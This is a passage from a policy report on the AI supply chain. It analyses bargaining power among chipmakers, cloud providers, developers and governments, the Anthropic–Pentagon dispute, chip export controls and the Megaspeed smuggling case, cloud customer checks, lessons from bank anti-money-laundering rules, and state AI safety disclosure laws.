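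Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, or about one million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would add 660,000, which it puts at roughly a third of China's computing power. The combined figure is close to what OpenAI alone used. It excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI's conversion relies on the chips' rated speeds, which can differ from their speeds in practice. By this measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China. As Huawei supplies more chips, Chinese developers lose less if Nvidia refuses to sell to them.

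The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also gain influence by publishing many of their models' weights. A customer who loses access to an American model can run one of these instead. The substitute may be weaker, but it limits how much an American developer can demand from its customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw their models, as the order of June 2026 showed, but many customers could switch to a rival within days. The two companies have a much weaker bargaining position with cloud providers, which they can't replace so quickly. SpaceX and Google are less exposed because they own large data centres. All the frontier developers would lose income from a rule that delayed releases, but they might gain from one that only required paperwork, since a company with thousands of staff can write a safety plan more easily than a small competitor.

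### Investors, landlords and rivals

Some companies have more than one role, such as Nvidia, which both sells chips and invests in companies that use them. In the nine months to 25 October, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also committed $32 billion to neoclouds, smaller companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, and has guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data-centre project in Ohio. Its commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

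James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a slump would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and cause losses on its investments. A strict safety rule could have a similar effect if a regulator used it to hold back OpenAI's next model, because OpenAI might buy fewer chips and Nvidia's stake in it could lose value. Nvidia therefore has less reason to report a customer's violations than a supplier that only sells chips would have.

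The cloud providers face the same conflict. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. As an invented example, suppose a provider earns $5 billion a year from renting chips to a developer and owns $40 billion of its shares. If suspending the developer for breaking a safety rule cut the share price by a fifth, the provider would lose $8 billion on its shares, more than a year's rental income. A large shareholder also has some interest in preventing an accident that could ruin the company. But it would weigh only its own losses, and the public's losses from a serious accident could be far larger.

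Rivals also depend on one another. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google through its own AI developer, and it rents computing power to both. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, and Meta has signed deals to rent from Google. These arrangements give competitors some ability to observe and stop one another, which would be a strength under Khan and Roy's account of horizontal checks. But they also make disputes expensive for both sides. A supplier that cut off a rival over safety would appear to be trying to win customers, and might have to defend the decision in court.

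Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. If the purchase goes through, the company that sells most AI chips will also run the most obvious place for a government to go to get a dangerous model taken down. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to keep the site as open as the law allows, because more free models mean more demand for chips.

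### What governments can withhold

The United States has the widest range of tools. It can refuse export licences, cancel contracts, sue companies and prosecute their staff. Most frontier developers and hyperscalers have their headquarters there, and its export rules apply to many foreign factories that use American technology. But the government also buys from AI companies and promotes the industry. In August 2025, it bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. An official who wants to enforce a costly rule may have to argue with colleagues who want cheaper military software or faster investment.

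China can close its large market to foreign suppliers and restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic components need. Its government has strong authority over Chinese developers and might use it to enforce safety rules, but it also wants those developers to catch up with American companies. If domestic chipmaking grows as expected, China would be less vulnerable to foreign pressure. Analysts suggest that Chinese AI chips will supply 90 per cent of the country's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

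Taiwan and the Netherlands can each block exports by a company the whole industry needs, TSMC and ASML respectively. Both would find it hard to use this power against American wishes, since Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and ASML's machines contain American parts. Their influence is greatest when they act with Washington. The European Union can restrict access to its rich market, but it has no cloud provider or chip designer as large as the American ones to replace a company that leaves.

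The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres. They could withdraw their investments from AI companies and wait for years, but their data centres need chips that the United States can refuse to license. The US government can therefore attach security conditions to the chips, and the Gulf states have a strong reason to accept those conditions. Compliance may still be poorly checked once the chips have arrived.

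### A map of holding power

The table summarises these positions. The figures above support its entries, but the judgements about staying power and interests come from applying Khan's framework and could be wrong. "Years" means an organisation could probably outlast a normal legal or commercial dispute.

| Organisation | What it can withhold, and from whom | How long it could hold out | What the others could use instead | Likely effect of safety rules on it |
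|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, from clouds and developers | Years against one customer; less against all the hyperscalers | Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei's in China | Loses from limits on exports or training; reporting duties on developers cost it little |
| TSMC | Manufacturing, from chip designers | Years against one customer; not long against the US | Samsung or SMIC, with far less capacity | Loses if demand for chips falls |
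| ASML | Lithography machines and servicing, from chipmakers | Years against one chipmaker | Older types of machine | Loses sales from export controls |
| Memory makers | Fast memory, from chip designers | Years, while the shortage lasts | One of the other two makers | Lose if demand for chips falls |
| Google | Computing power, chips and models, from developers and users | Years; it can use spare chips itself | Other clouds, with little spare capacity | Bears costs as a developer and as a cloud provider |
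| Amazon and Microsoft | Computing power, from developers | Years | Google, Oracle or neoclouds | Lose rent and share value if a developer stops work |
| Oracle and neoclouds | Computing power, from developers | Months, unless they find new tenants | Larger clouds | Lose more from an idle data centre |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models, from businesses and governments | Years against one customer; weeks against a main cloud provider | Rivals' models or open-weight ones | Lose from delays; may gain from paperwork that burdens small rivals |
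| Meta and SpaceX | Models, and in SpaceX's case computing power | Years; they own data centres | Rivals' models and clouds | Lose from delays |
| Leading Chinese developers | New open-weight models, from users worldwide | Years with state support, though short of chips | American models; copies already downloaded | Gain if rules bind only American rivals |
| United States | Licences, contracts and legal permission, from nearly everyone | Years, subject to courts and elections | Chinese suppliers, for some countries | Safer, but may give up some growth or military advantage |
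| China | Its market and rare earths, from foreign companies | Years | Other markets and slowly growing mines elsewhere | Gains if rules also restrain the US |
| European Union | Access to its market, from AI companies | Years in law; less if users miss the products | Other markets | Safer, but may get some products late |
| Taiwan and the Netherlands | Exports by TSMC and ASML, from chipmakers and designers | Years with US support; not long against the US | No full substitute | May lose exports and taxes |
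| Gulf states | Money, energy and sites, from developers and clouds | Years financially | Other investors and locations | May gain access to chips by accepting conditions |

The table suggests that many organisations could stop a frontier developer from working, but few would profit from doing so. In Khan and Roy's terms, more organisations have the power to enforce safety rules than have an interest in enforcing them. That interest would have to come mainly from governments, customers who fear harm, or rivals who see a violator gaining an advantage.

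### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, had a dispute that began with safety limits the company had set for itself. It shows how a contest can go when each side can manage without the other. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

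According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

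Even before the dispute, Anthropic could do without the contract and the Pentagon could do without Claude. At about $30,000 for a top Nvidia chip, the $200 million contract would have paid for fewer than 7,000 of them, while Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. The Pentagon also had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Neither side in Khan's game of chicken had much to fear from losing this deal, which helps explain why neither backed down.

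The Pentagon's designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose business well beyond the original contract. The government was using its relationships with other companies to make Anthropic's refusal more expensive, much like the regulator in the earlier example that suspends a company's licence during a dispute.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

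On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

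The courts did constrain the government, but Anthropic had to defeat both designations to get back into Pentagon work. Delay also favoured the Pentagon, because a customer may replace a company before the company wins its case. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon removed a supplier it distrusted, but it did not get Claude without the limits. Those limits applied only to what Claude could do for the military, not to the models the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. They would have had more effect if every leading developer had insisted on them, but each developer could win business by accepting the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic had refused.

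One case can't show how the government would treat a company it could not replace. If Claude had been the only model able to do some vital military task, the Pentagon might have accepted Anthropic's limits, or it might have looked for a way to force the company to drop them.

### Do technology companies now rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers because societies depend on digital systems those companies control. AI has strengthened this argument. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a government that wants to use a frontier model usually has to buy it from a private developer. Regulators also rely on developers for much of what they know about the models.

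People often support the claim with a poor measure of power, comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product. Gross domestic product measures a year's output, while market value is what investors would pay for a company's shares. The company can't spend that value in a dispute. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in 2025 and had fallen to $3.7 trillion by 18 November 2026, according to Osmonbekov, even though its revenue had doubled.

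Revenue is a better comparison. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would take in about $463 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the US federal government collects. That would look much larger beside a small country's revenue, but even a small country has powers that Nvidia lacks, such as closing a data centre on its territory or arresting the manager.

The events of 2026 mostly support the view that a powerful state can prevail over a single company. Anthropic quickly obeyed the June letter and failed to stop its exclusion from Pentagon systems. Nvidia planned for a quarter without data-centre processor sales in China. In each case, the government either made an otherwise legal transaction illegal or excluded a supplier by official order, which no company can do. The companies could appeal mainly to courts and officials of the same state.

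These cases are weaker evidence of what happens when a government wants to restrain the whole industry. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other developers remained available. If the US government tried to halt every frontier training run, it would have no substitute supplier, and it would threaten investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Developers, builders, electricity companies and pension funds would all have reason to object. The government would probably still win a direct confrontation, but expecting such a damaging fight could deter it from issuing the order.

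## Will chip sellers and cloud providers police their customers?

Governments cannot follow every AI chip from the factory to its final user, so they ask the companies in between to do some of the tracking. A chip seller has to turn away buyers who might pass its products on to China. Under several proposals, a cloud provider would have to find out who is renting its chips and report very large training runs. Both duties mean turning away paying customers, and a company has little reason to do that unless serving them would cost it more than the lost business.

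### How US chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A sale goes through up to five steps:

1. The seller rates the chip. The main measure multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The H100 scores 15,832. A second test, based on performance for the chip's size, catches some smaller chips.
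2. The seller checks the destination. Advanced chips need a licence to go to China, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Other buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand needed no licence in 2024 and 2025.
3. The seller checks the buyer against the Entity List, a government blacklist, and looks for warning signs such as a new company with no history in the business.
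4. If the sale needs a licence, BIS considers the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments. It can refuse, or attach conditions.
5. After delivery, officials may visit the buyer to see whether the chips are there. BIS can also add a buyer to the Entity List or send the seller an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

Sellers have to stop a sale well before they have proof of smuggling. Under the export regulations, a company counts as knowing a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. So asking no questions is legally risky, but only if someone later investigates. The controls also rely on somebody being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and notice when it leaves through a third country. Ansari points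 out that the controls provide neither ability.

### How chips get to China

The simplest way to evade the controls is resale. For example, a distributor in Malaysia can buy servers legally and ship them to China under a false description. If the seller asks who the final user is, the smuggler can set up a shell company with a local address and a plausible plan for a data centre. Inspections can fail too. In a case that began in March 2026, prosecutors allege that a group including a co-founder of a US server maker replaced servers that had already gone with dummies for inspectors to count.

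A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. Its Singapore subsidiary cannot buy an H100 without a licence, because the parent is Chinese, but a locally owned company can buy the chip and rent it to the subsidiary. BIS warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows a customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning does not cover ordinary commercial training. Authorities in the country hosting the chips could still cut the customer off, which they can't do once the chips are in China.

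### What enforcement can catch

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents. Both ranges are very wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

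BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it $191 million for 2024 and $235 million for 2026, to cover all kinds of exports. In its latest quarter, Nvidia made $235 million in profit about every eight hours. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The Justice Department has brought several cases. In one, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips, or less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Every billion dollars of chips is about 5 per cent of that estimate, so larger cases matter more. But prosecutors usually announce charges after the chips are gone.

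A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Companies usually pay less. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei hard drives worth about $1.1 billion. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. But a fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above one half, and few smuggling routes appear to carry a risk close to that.

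### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia servers and rented out computing power. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's internal records (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). The entries add up to about $13.3 billion, though that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, was a frequent customer. Two entries record refundable deposits from Apex, one of $2.12 billion and one of $1.52 billion.

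Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought much of its equipment from Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Its largest orders from Aivres included about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 processors, or around 52,000 chips at the usual eight per server. One order was for 2,248 servers, which matches the number of computing modules in a $445 million agreement Megaspeed had, apparently also with Apex. The match suggests that Megaspeed was buying hardware with one Chinese customer in mind. That could be legal if the chips stayed outside China and the customer only rented them. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone had obtained the licences that some of the deals may have needed.

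The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, along with six other companies, including Apex. The official notice cites a significant risk of diversion but does not state that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

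Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed when the company was already at the centre of a crisis at Nvidia, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The timing suggests that publicity did more than the investigation to bring about the decision, although Commerce may have been waiting for evidence.

#### What Nvidia's executives said

Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees on 1 December. In his prepared statement, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had sent no restricted chips to China. Both statements describe what he believed, but the legal test also covers what a company chose not to find out.

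In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. Under questioning, he no longer denied that it happens and called it a "complex problem". He did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped the sales. He said compliance was the job of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, which chose what to emphasise.

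In his own interview the next day, Teter testified that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had raised no concerns when Nvidia vetted it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). The committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another majority summary, reports that he said he ordered a halt to Megaspeed sales in October 2025, but that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia. It also reports that he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

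Teter testified that he told Huang about the block on Megaspeed "right away", while Huang said he had learned of it "quite a bit later" (Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'*, 2026). An Nvidia spokesperson had given a different date for the block, June 2025, which is four months before the date Teter gave. Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for Blackwell systems from Aivres in July 2025, between those two dates. A block on Nvidia's direct sales would not have stopped such an order unless Aivres knew about the block and complied.

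#### What others allege, and what is still unknown

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, accused Huang of wilful blindness. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also blamed the administration for not telling Nvidia about its concerns. President Trump has stood by Huang throughout (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026).

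Prosecutors went further on 8 December, when they charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, with using his companies as a front to order Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, and with coordinating shipments there. Some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao and one co-defendant are fugitives and the third defendant is awaiting trial, so no court has tested the evidence. The department has said it has no evidence that Huang himself broke the law, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

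It is also unclear what the government told Nvidia. The company says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has demanded a list of all such letters since January 2025. When Teter asked BIS officials about their investigation, they replied that sharing information would be "highly unusual". If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia had the sales records and BIS had the suspicions, but neither had all the relevant information.

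### Washington's own changes of policy

A company is more likely to build an expensive system for refusing customers if it expects the rule to last. The rules on selling chips to China have changed often:

| Date | US policy | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most advanced chips | Nvidia designs slower versions for China, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to those versions | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
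| January to May 2025 | President Biden's administration issues a worldwide licensing system; President Trump's withdraws it | Southeast Asian sales stay largely free of licences |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Nvidia writes off billions of dollars of stock |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 per cent of the revenue for the government | Nvidia can return to the market |
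| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with a 25 per cent charge | Nvidia prepares to export the H200 |

Within nine months, Washington went from blocking the H20 to allowing the H200, a chip almost seven times as powerful on the government's measure (15,832 versus 2,368). The controls on Chinese subsidiaries have been just as unstable. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which would have exposed many shell buyers. Six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

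The H200 decision also gave the government a financial interest in sales. Teter testified that a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft security conditions for these exports. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and, at Kessler's request, presented their suggested changes to US officials. The future buyers, whom the conditions were meant to restrain, therefore commented on them through the company that would profit from the sale. This is a warning sign of regulatory capture, although regulators often consult an industry about whether a condition is workable. To show that capture happened, someone would have to compare the drafts and find that the buyers' changes weakened the final conditions.

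### Identity checks for cloud customers

Rules for cloud providers could stop customers from renting computing power to get around chip export controls, and could help governments find large domestic training runs. These are usually called know-your-customer rules, after the duties on banks. A provider would verify a customer's identity, its real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work.

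The United States came close to adopting such rules. An order from January 2021 told Commerce to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs. Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later. The 2021 order is still in force, but it places no duty on providers until Commerce issues a final rule. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for using controlled chips over the internet. On 4 December, committee chairmen Mast and Moolenaar were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year (*Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

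The technology is less of an obstacle than the law. Ansari rates identity checks as achievable in the near term and the use of billing records as possible now. One proposal that he describes would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The totals would be hard to overlook. For a run of 10^26 operations on chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

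10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost almost $140 million. A customer could split the work among ten providers, but each would still receive an order of nearly $14 million, and training across several sites is slower and harder. The checks would work much less well for smaller runs, such as one that removes the safeguards from an existing model, because thousands of ordinary customers place orders of that size.

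A company like Megaspeed is harder to police. If its main business is renting to Chinese customers, it would learn nothing new from an honest identity check. A rule would have to forbid the rentals or require a licence for them, and someone would have to enforce it in Singapore or Malaysia. The United States could do so indirectly by making compliance a condition of receiving chips, since the company would need more chips to stay in business.

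### Chips that report their location

A chip could help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away by cable. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, whose nearest province is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed up the signal. The remaining way to cheat is to have another device near the server answer for the chip, which requires stealing the chip's secret key.

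Recent Nvidia chips already carry such a key, which makes location checks much closer to practical use than the tamper-proof operation counters proposed for treaties. In late 2025, Nvidia built optional software that lets data-centre owners track their own chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips and require sellers to report any chips they learn have been diverted.

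Smugglers would not volunteer for an optional system, so its value depends on making it compulsory before the chips leave the factory or the server maker. A smuggler could still disconnect a chip from the internet. The lost contact would be a clue, but it would help only if someone were required to investigate. Teter's remark about 50 missing Blackwell chips suggests that a seller free to decide how many missing chips warrant an investigation may set the number high.

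Nvidia also has a commercial reason to be cautious about tracking its chips. Chinese officials summoned the company in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown features, and Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. If the law required AMD and other American sellers to track their chips too, customers couldn't avoid tracking by switching to an American rival, but Chinese customers would have another reason to buy from Huawei.

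### What happened when banks had to police their customers

Banks in the United States have had duties of this kind since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required them to report cash transactions above $10,000. For years, many largely ignored the requirement. In 1985, the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion of cash transfers. Its fine was only $500,000, but the case caused a public scandal, and dozens of other banks then admitted violations.

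Banks built large compliance departments later, as the penalties for failure grew. In 1992, Congress gave regulators the power to close a bank convicted of money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001, it required every bank to verify its customers' identities and run a full anti-money-laundering programme, with a named officer in charge and independent testing. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures in its controls. Banks also check one another. A foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank to move dollars, and the American bank can close that account if the foreign bank looks too risky.

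The rules for chip sellers lack several of these features. Banks must report suspicious customers to the Treasury, and the law protects them if a customer sues, but exporters have no general duty to report. The Treasury can also send banks the names of suspects, and the banks must normally search their records and reply within two weeks. If Commerce had been able to do the same with Nvidia and its server makers in 2024, those companies might have identified Megaspeed's orders much sooner.

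#### TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate programme to prevent it. The bank paid about $3.1 billion. Prosecutors found that between January 2018 and April 2024 its automatic monitoring did not cover $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92 per cent of the total by value. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One launderer gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 for their help.

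TD had a compliance department, written policies and a responsible officer throughout, but it underfunded them because managers expected the department to keep its budget flat while the bank grew. Staff recognised some of the criminals and joked about it in internal messages, but nobody with enough authority stopped the business. An AI company or chip seller could have the same problem. An outsider can easily confirm that a compliance team exists, but not that it can refuse a profitable customer.

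The case also shows that enforcement can be slow even against a closely supervised industry. TD had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity linked to a fraud. The 2024 penalty was more than 80 times as large, and a regulator capped the assets of TD's American retail banks at about $434 billion. The cap may matter more than the fine, since it limits profits until the regulator lifts it. A comparable penalty for Nvidia would be a limit on its exports until an outside monitor was satisfied with its checks on customers.

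#### Does the system reduce crime?

The evidence that anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime is weak. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money moving through the financial system. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) calculates that the rules recover about 0.1 per cent of criminal funds and cost banks and other businesses more than 100 times what they recover. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed its members and found that investigators followed up a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports.

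These figures count only what authorities seized or pursued, so they miss other ways a rule can work, such as making laundering more expensive or persuading some criminals not to try. Nobody knows how much crime there would be without the rules. Banks also have an interest in finding the rules wasteful. The record does establish that governments can make a whole industry build large compliance systems, but it is harder to show that the systems achieve their purpose.

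Chips are in some ways easier to control than money, because they have serial numbers, relatively few companies sell them in bulk, and investigators can count them. But dirty money has to keep passing through banks, and each time someone has another chance to notice it. A smuggled chip can run for years without its maker seeing it again, except perhaps for repairs or software updates. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the first sale, unless chips report their location.

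### Who has the power and interest to enforce these rules?

The table applies Khan and Roy's test of power, capabilities and interests. The judgements in it are not theirs.

| Organisation | Power | Capabilities | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Very strong: few buyers can replace its best chips | Has detailed sales records, but earns its living from volume | Weak unless a bad sale puts its other sales at risk |
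| Large clouds | Strong: they can suspend a customer at once | Depend on the trust of businesses and governments | Moderate: most have other customers for scarce chips |
| Small clouds with many Chinese customers | Strong over a customer, weak against Nvidia | May depend on the business the rule would stop | Very weak |
| Commerce Department | Strong over American companies, weaker abroad | Small staff; depends on companies for information | Divided between security, exports and revenue |

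During a shortage, Nvidia loses as little as TSMC does by refusing one buyer, but it has other reasons to avoid careful checks. They may delay a large deal or offend a good customer, and Nvidia wants to keep Chinese developers using its technology. Huang told the House committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. Nvidia will therefore probably obey a direct order at once, as it has done before, but do much less about indirect buyers. When the shortage ends, even that limited checking will become more expensive.

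Large cloud providers would probably comply with rules requiring them to verify customers' identities, since they already check customers for payment and sanctions purposes. They may even welcome such rules, because the cost would fall more heavily on small competitors. Small providers outside the United States are more likely to evade the rules, and large providers cannot easily see or report what those rivals are doing.

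American cloud companies and AI developers lose from smuggling because it sends scarce chips to their Chinese competitors. They could be a useful check on other companies if they knew more about chip sales, but Nvidia and its server makers hold most of that information, and the Commerce Department keeps its investigations confidential. A shared registry of large chip sales could give cloud companies and developers the information, although companies would object to showing their orders to competitors.

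The controls are currently enforced against open sales by large American companies but evaded through resale. They would be much more likely to work with compulsory location checks and penalties that threaten a seller's wider business. This judgement would look wrong if Nvidia began to cut off large, profitable customers on its own evidence, before a government inquiry or a newspaper had named them.

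## Do disclosure laws bind companies that write their own safety plans?

Anthropic published a plan for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. The plans were voluntary until California made them compulsory in 2026. New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's a year later. All three states let each company decide how strict its plan is, and can penalise it for breaking the limits it sets. Lawmakers therefore don't have to design safety tests for a technology they know less well than the companies do, but a company can choose limits that are easy to meet.

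### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, but most of its duties fall on large developers (those with revenue above $500 million). A large developer must publish a plan that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The plan must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

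The developer must then follow its plan. It can rewrite the plan at any time, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, though it can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details. It also breaks the law if it makes a seriously misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

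Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires. Large developers send it summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to it. The public can't obtain these documents, but the office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents every year from January 2027.

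SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
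| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Higher for later violations than for the first |

New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write more detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and the legislature would have to pass those changes.

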